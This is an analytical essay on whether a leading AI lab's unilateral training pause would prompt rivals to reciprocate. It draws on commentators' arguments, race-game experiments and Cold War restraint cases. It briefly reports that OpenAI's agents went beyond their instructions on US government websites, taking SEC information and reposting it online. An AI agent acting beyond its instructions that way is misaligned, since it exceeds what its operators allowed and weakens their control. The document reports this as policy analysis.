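Mowshowitz argued that people who quit leading labs and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, which partly supports this claim but doesn't show that Coxon caused the publication. Alexander thought that SURA would hurt the chances of both a global pause and Plan C.

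Lifland wants an immediate pause for a different reason. He thinks it would buy time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If negotiations failed because China's government was determined to race, he would have the United States resume AI development as slowly as it could without losing to China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

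Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, was more skeptical about persuasion. He argued that companies will treat warnings as a ploy if they come from people who would oppose AI under any circumstances, just as an army distrusts a losing enemy that asks for a ceasefire. This objection is reasonable for a campaign run by AI's opponents, but it applies less to a pause by a leading developer, because the developer has a great deal to gain if AI goes well and gives up some of that by pausing.

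None of these writers could know how a competitor or China's government would respond if a leading lab stopped completely. A company can try a temporary pause without knowing this. If nobody follows by the deadline, the company will have learned that and lost a few weeks. But a failed trial might not settle the question, because a government could need months to agree on a response.

### How much of the lead a pause would use up

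Decker argued that safety-minded companies need a lead and some market power to sustain monitoring and delays. If they paused now, he said, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, and compared a pause in 2026 to OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019, which he considers silly in hindsight.

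A developer with a 13-week lead would lose about 31% of it by stopping all research for four weeks while its rivals kept up the same pace. It would lose less if it halted only pretraining, as Anthropic did in November. But a pause that gives up less of the lead also gains less time, and rivals can learn less from it.

Whether the trial is worthwhile also depends on when a week of lead is most valuable. Suppose the four-week trial would bring about a joint pause of 26 weeks if rivals followed. If every week is equally valuable, the trial is worthwhile when the chance that rivals follow is above about 15%. If a week of lead just before superintelligence will be worth three times as much as a week of joint pause now, the chance has to be above about 46%. Decker could accept the first calculation and still reject the trial because a week of lead will be worth more later.

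These figures leave out two benefits of pausing. The company can do safety work during the trial, as Irving intends. It also avoids the harm of racing to protect its lead, which brings dangerous AI closer and may help followers by showing them what is possible. Mowshowitz gave weight to this second benefit and thought that reasonable forms of SURA would probably help even under Plan C. But he agreed with Alexander that a global pause might well fail and that people need to prepare for that.

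Decker also argued that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause until it is solved would never end. This objection applies to OpenAI's promise to wait for "more evidence of alignment" if the company wanted certainty. A trial pause avoids the problem by ending on a fixed date if nobody follows, but if rivals did follow, they would still have to agree on when to resume.

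### Whether a joint promise is easier to get than a pause

Irving disputed that it is easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to get it to pause alone, even though the promise doesn't require it to pause when others refuse. To honor such a promise, a company has to decide whether ambiguous evidence about its competitors is good enough, while also working out how they will respond to its decision. He doesn't think companies tend to act on such evidence. A company that pauses alone can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, then adapt the definition as others join.

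Anthropic's experience supports both sides. The company replaced its unconditional pledge with the conditional one in Appendix A, so the conditional promise was easier to obtain on paper. But Anthropic says it may often be unable to tell whether the conditions hold, and the delay it carried out in November was one it could define and begin on its own.

A better-written matching offer would remove some of that difficulty. It could name the competitors that have to join, how many chips they may use for pretraining, the starting date, and the inspector who decides whether everyone has complied. Companies would have less to interpret but would find it harder to agree on the terms.

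### Whether a plan to resume weakens the signal

A company gives up less by pausing if it plans to resume, so an opportunist is more willing to imitate the pause. A rival that sees a four-week trial pause should therefore learn less about whether the company is an opportunist than if the company had irreversibly given up a year of training.

But the same plan gives a rival a reason to hold back too. An opportunistic Birch can race alone indefinitely if Alder never resumes. If Alder will resume in four weeks unless Birch also holds back, Birch has to choose between joint restraint and a race against Alder, and the race is worse even for an opportunist.

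Leaving out the plan to resume would help only if a rival believed the pause was unconditional. After February 2026, few rivals would believe that of Anthropic, and most would expect any company to resume once a competitor was about to overtake it. By stating its conditions in advance, a company at least lets rivals know how to keep the pause going. The company can also resume without breaking its word, although it may then face less embarrassment if it resumes too soon.

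### Who counts as careful

Buterin objected mainly on moral grounds. He argued that Plan C amounts to openly trying to win the race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys build dangerous AI first. He preferred a rule that would still have good results if everybody followed it.

His objection also exposes a weakness in escape clauses. Suppose Alder and Birch each promise to hold back unless a reckless rival is close. If each thinks it is careful and the other is reckless, both clauses apply and both companies race. Even if both are sincere and fully informed about each other's progress, they may disagree about whose safeguards are good enough.

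Alexander answered that his first choice was a mutual pause and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But if both failed, he didn't think the better side should surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply, in which he compared this to a country that favors nuclear disarmament but keeps its weapons while its enemies have theirs.

Pace offered a different comparison. He imagined drug cartels arming themselves to overthrow Mexico's government, and a militia planning to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would be very unlikely to reward the militia.

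The two comparisons differ on how much a careful company adds to the danger. A country that keeps its weapons may deter an attack without using them, while a company that builds superintelligence itself creates a risk of losing control. In the Alder and Birch example, *m* is that added risk. If *m* is small, Alder loses by stopping while Birch races. If *m* is above 2, Alder does better to stop even if Birch never does, so announcing a plan to resume would be a bluff.

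## Whether rivals have returned restraint

The argument over stopping alone depends largely on how rivals would respond. No leading developer has stopped completely, so there is no direct evidence, but there is related evidence from laboratory games, the Cold War and AI companies' conduct since 2022. All of it is hard to interpret, because two rivals may hold back at the same time in response to the same outside event rather than to each other. A rival returns restraint only if it holds back more than it would have if the first side had carried on.

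### An AI race with volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe also paid more each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

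At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, the faster option, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for equilibria among four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Opening with Safe and then copying is an equilibrium only when the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who both do this stay Safe and earn an average of 59 units each. If one of them instead opens with Unsafe and then copies, that player's average rises to about 62 when the maximum risk is 60%, but falls to about 47 when it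 is 90%.

The main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance, were wrong. Players in the 90% group were no more careful than players in the 60% group. After the first round, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Players' general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behavior either. A 10% group that the researchers added later did take more risks, choosing Unsafe 64% of the time.

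The results on restraint come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. In one model, players had 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would therefore choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. In the fullest model, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by 1.8 for a player who had just chosen Safe.

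The evidence that players raced when they fell behind, the finding that gave the paper its title, is weaker. In the fullest model, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.30, *p* = 0.048). If the model omits the player's first move, the coefficient is −0.24 and not statistically significant. Players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, raced slightly more when they were ahead.

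The copying effect is also smaller in the type of model the researchers originally planned, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking. The coefficient in that model is 0.28, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Even the larger estimates don't prove that one player's caution caused the other's, because each move depends on everything earlier in the race. A reckless player might provoke a rival into racing and then race again out of the same recklessness, rather than in response to the rival.

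In one respect, restraint was easier in the game than it would be in a real AI race, because each player saw exactly what the rival had just done. Even so, players raced in more than half of their decisions. The game also leaves out the harm that Alder and Birch fear most, which is harm from a rival's accident, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same game, in races of two to five players. Some models could recite the rules but kept poor track of the race or miscalculated payoffs, and describing the game differently could change their choices. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how executives behave, but one of its findings applies to companies too. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded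 quite differently to their opponents. For example, a model that copies its rival rewards restraint, while one that alternates between Safe and Unsafe whatever its rival does would not, even though both may play Unsafe half the time.

### Leading by example

Economists have also studied *public-goods games* in which one person goes first. Players can keep their money or put it into a pot that benefits everyone. In a version published in 2007 by Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund, two players each had one unit to keep or contribute. Each contributed unit paid both players 0, 0.75 or 1.5 units, with equal probability.

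Suppose only the leader knows whether each contributed unit returns 0, 0.75 or 1.5 to each player. A follower who sees her contribute can rule out 0. The other two values average 1.125, so the follower does better to contribute than to keep the unit. The leader should therefore contribute even when the value is 0.75, because she gets 1.5 if the follower copies her and only 1 if both keep their units.

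In the experiment, going first raised contributions when only the leader knew the value, but made no significant difference when both players knew it. Followers apparently responded to what the leader's choice revealed about the pot rather than to her generosity. A developer's pause might work the same way, by showing rivals that the developer has seen something worrying. If so, a pause would do little to influence a rival that already knows as much about the danger.

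A 2003 experiment by Erling Moxnes and Eline van der Heijden is closer to restraint because it used a "public bad", an investment that paid the player who made it but harmed the whole group. When a leader set a good example first, followers invested about 13% less than players in groups without a leader. If rivals responded similarly, a developer that gave up half its speed would get much less restraint in return.

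### Four Cold War cases

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research. The country destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The sacrifice was fairly small, because American planners doubted that germs would be much use in battle and the country kept its nuclear weapons. Foreign governments could see the announcement and some of the destruction, but they couldn't rule out secret weapons work.

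The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned such weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. It then secretly expanded its program to tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

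The Soviet leaders may just have seen a chance to get ahead, but they may also have doubted that the Americans had stopped. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that US intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret program. If he is right, one part of the American government was undermining the signal another part had sent. Soviet biologists also had reason to favor a military program, because it paid for modern laboratories.

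The Soviet Union began its own trial pause on August 6, 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev's new government stopped testing nuclear weapons. It promised not to resume before the end of the year, and to wait longer if the United States also stopped. Outsiders could check the pause unusually well with seismometers, and in 1986 Gorbachev let American scientists from a private group set some up near the main test site in Kazakhstan.

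The Reagan administration kept testing. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after more than 18 months and over 20 American tests. American officials said that the Soviets had finished a busy series of tests just before the halt, so they gave up little by stopping. They also remembered 1961, when the Soviet Union had ended an earlier halt with a huge series of explosions. But the United States also had reasons to test that seismic monitoring could not remove. It had new weapons to test, and its government thought it needed testing for as long as it relied on nuclear deterrence.

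The Soviet halt to nuclear testing persuaded some Americans. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to restrict US tests if the Soviets accepted the same limits, but it dropped the restriction before the Reykjavik summit that October.

Gorbachev gave up more in his next gesture. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. NATO feared those divisions because they could have led a surprise attack. The withdrawal would be visible to satellites and reporters. Kydd treats such cuts as concessions an aggressor would not have made.

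Washington responded slowly. President George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989 and spent months reviewing policy. In May he proposed that each side limit its troops stationed in Europe to 275,000, which would have sent home about 30,000 Americans and roughly ten times as many Soviet soldiers. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft.

The Soviet economy could hardly support such a large army, so Gorbachev might have cut it whatever he expected from the West. Western governments also wanted to save money, and NATO had much less to fear after the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, so it might have cut its forces even if Gorbachev had not announced his own cuts. His decision not to send troops to save those governments was probably better evidence of his intentions than the cuts he had announced.

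The quickest exchange came in 1991. On September 27, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but didn't wait for an answer. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. The two governments negotiated no treaty or inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not made all the cuts it promised.

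Both sides already wanted to be rid of many of these weapons, so Bush's announcement did not have to persuade Gorbachev to give up something he badly wanted. The American weapons in Germany had such short ranges that they would have hit Germany itself or its newly democratic neighbors. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, both governments feared that the Soviet government might lose control of its warheads. Bush's announcement probably got the Soviet weapons withdrawn sooner and gave Gorbachev an answer to generals who objected to disarming alone.

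### Frameworks that spread faster than restraint

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and many of them modeled theirs on it. OpenAI published its framework within three months and Google DeepMind within eight.

Rivals had reasons besides Anthropic's example to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish them, and California now requires them from the largest developers. But Williams and Freund point out that company frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic may therefore have influenced its rivals partly by giving governments a practice they could require of other developers.

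Copying a rival's safety framework is much easier than slowing down. A company can publish a framework quickly, and the framework requires little of it until a model crosses one of the thresholds. In April 2025, 16 months after OpenAI published its first framework, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers days for safety checks that had once taken months. The frameworks may have improved the filters and tests that companies use, but their spread doesn't show that anyone trained or released models more slowly.

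Amodei thinks that good practices spread more powerfully when the leading company sets the example, but he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. A developer that stays in the lead could therefore get rivals to copy its safety policy while also pushing them to move faster.

Williams and Freund feared that rivals would copy Anthropic's retreat of February 2026. Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge and moved protection against state-backed thieves from its commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started with strong safeguards that it could lower.

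So far the evidence doesn't show that any rival weakened its framework in response to Anthropic's retreat. The clauses that let OpenAI and Google DeepMind take other developers' safeguards into account date from 2025, before the retreat, so it can't have caused them. But a company's managers could have planned a stricter policy and quietly dropped it after February without anyone outside noticing.

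Anthropic delayed releasing Claude in 2022, and its rivals showed no restraint in return. After ChatGPT came out, Google announced its own chatbot in February 2023, and Anthropic released Claude that March, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. But this hardly tests whether rivals return restraint, because OpenAI didn't know about the delay.

### What companies did after September 2026

Berkowitz described the position that the heads of the four biggest labs took on September 12 as safety before growth, "even at a cost". The following weeks gave them a chance to accept that cost. The main pauses of 2026, including OpenAI's earlier one, were these:

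| When | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models, with no restart date | Its agents' behavior on government websites |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

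OpenAI's first pause came before the September statements, so it can't have been a response to them. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company was also shifting resources toward safety. But smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Siddiqui reported that by September 11, Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Before Amodei's essay appeared, he was evidently already thinking about how competitors would act.

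The second pause began 13 days after that essay, but OpenAI had a more immediate reason for it. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company announced the halt hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, they took already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future.

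The halt covered training, evaluation and some uses of the company's most powerful models with outside tools. Four days later OpenAI released a new model that it rated "Critical" for hacking ability, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026). OpenAI may have finished training that model before the halt, so the release didn't necessarily break it. But a rival watching only OpenAI's products would have seen no sign of a slowdown.

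Anthropic's delay followed two months later, but neither company gave the other's pause as its reason. Both were reacting to the same alarming events that summer, and both faced worried staff and a hostile Congress. The sequence could be the kind of exchange Osgood hoped for, but under these conditions the two companies might also have slowed down at about the same time without either influencing the other.

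OpenAI's Sam Altman responded within hours to Anthropic's November announcement by calling for limits on how far superintelligence can outstrip people, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Under his proposal, the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. In the accompanying essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Neither Landymore nor Lotz reported that OpenAI had matched Anthropic's delay, but by early December it had had less than a week to decide whether to do so.

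### Whether the pace changed

Other measures show no clear slowdown either. Anthropic's share offering gave it more money to spend, and neither it nor OpenAI cut its chip orders as part of its pause. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. In November, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

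This doesn't prove that nobody held back. Companies had trained many of the autumn's models before the September statements, so a slowdown that began then might not show up in products until 2027. Outsiders also can't see how fast the companies would have gone otherwise. A company that doubled its speed when it could have tripled it would be showing restraint, but outsiders would see only the acceleration. Amodei predicted in his September essay that after a slowdown "Progress will still seem fast". Cheng (2026) quoted that line in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* while asking whether the agreement was a turning point.

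The American government gave Chinese rivals a conflicting signal. In the week of OpenAI's second pause, Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. A Chinese official might reasonably pay more attention to the president than to a company. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts saw the achievements of Google DeepMind, which built a champion Go program, as an extension of American state power. If they see Anthropic the same way, they may regard its delay as a minor part of a national effort that is still speeding up.

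### Cost, visibility and the rival's own interest

Each of these cases combined three things that could affect a rival's response.

| Restraint | Cost | What the rival could see | Rival's own interest in stopping | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Low | The announcement and some destruction | Weak | Expanded its program in secret |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 | Moderate | Almost everything | Weak | Kept testing |
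| Soviet troops, 1988 | High | Most of the withdrawal | Fairly strong | Offered modest cuts, then signed a treaty |
| US short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low | Some withdrawals, but not the warhead count | Strong | Announced similar cuts in eight days |
| Claude, 2022 | Unclear at the time | Rumors of the chatbot, not the delay | Weak | Launched ChatGPT sooner |
| OpenAI's training, 2026 | Unknown | Little beyond the announcements | Mixed | Anthropic later delayed pretraining, for its own stated reasons |

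The rival's own interest fits the outcomes better than how much the other side gave up or how easily its restraint could be verified. The Soviet test halt was the easiest restraint to verify, but it failed. The 1991 withdrawals succeeded although neither side could count the other's warheads. The United States gave up little in both 1969 and 1991, but only the 1991 restraint succeeded. The lack of inspections still mattered in the 1969 case, because the Soviet Union could hardly have hidden such a large program from regular inspections. But it might have refused to sign a treaty that required them.

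These few famous cases are not a fair sample. Hindsight may also lead us to assume that a country that kept going had little interest in stopping. The nuclear test halt offers a partial check on this, because Moscow tried it twice. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another one-year halt, and within a year Congress had imposed one on the United States. Seismometers could detect tests in both periods, but by the second the Cold War was over and the United States had less use for new warheads.

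An AI developer's interest in pausing could also change, perhaps after an accident that hurts it more than the 2026 incidents hurt OpenAI. A company that ignored a rival's six-week pause in November might then match an identical pause a year later, even if the evidence for pausing was no stronger.
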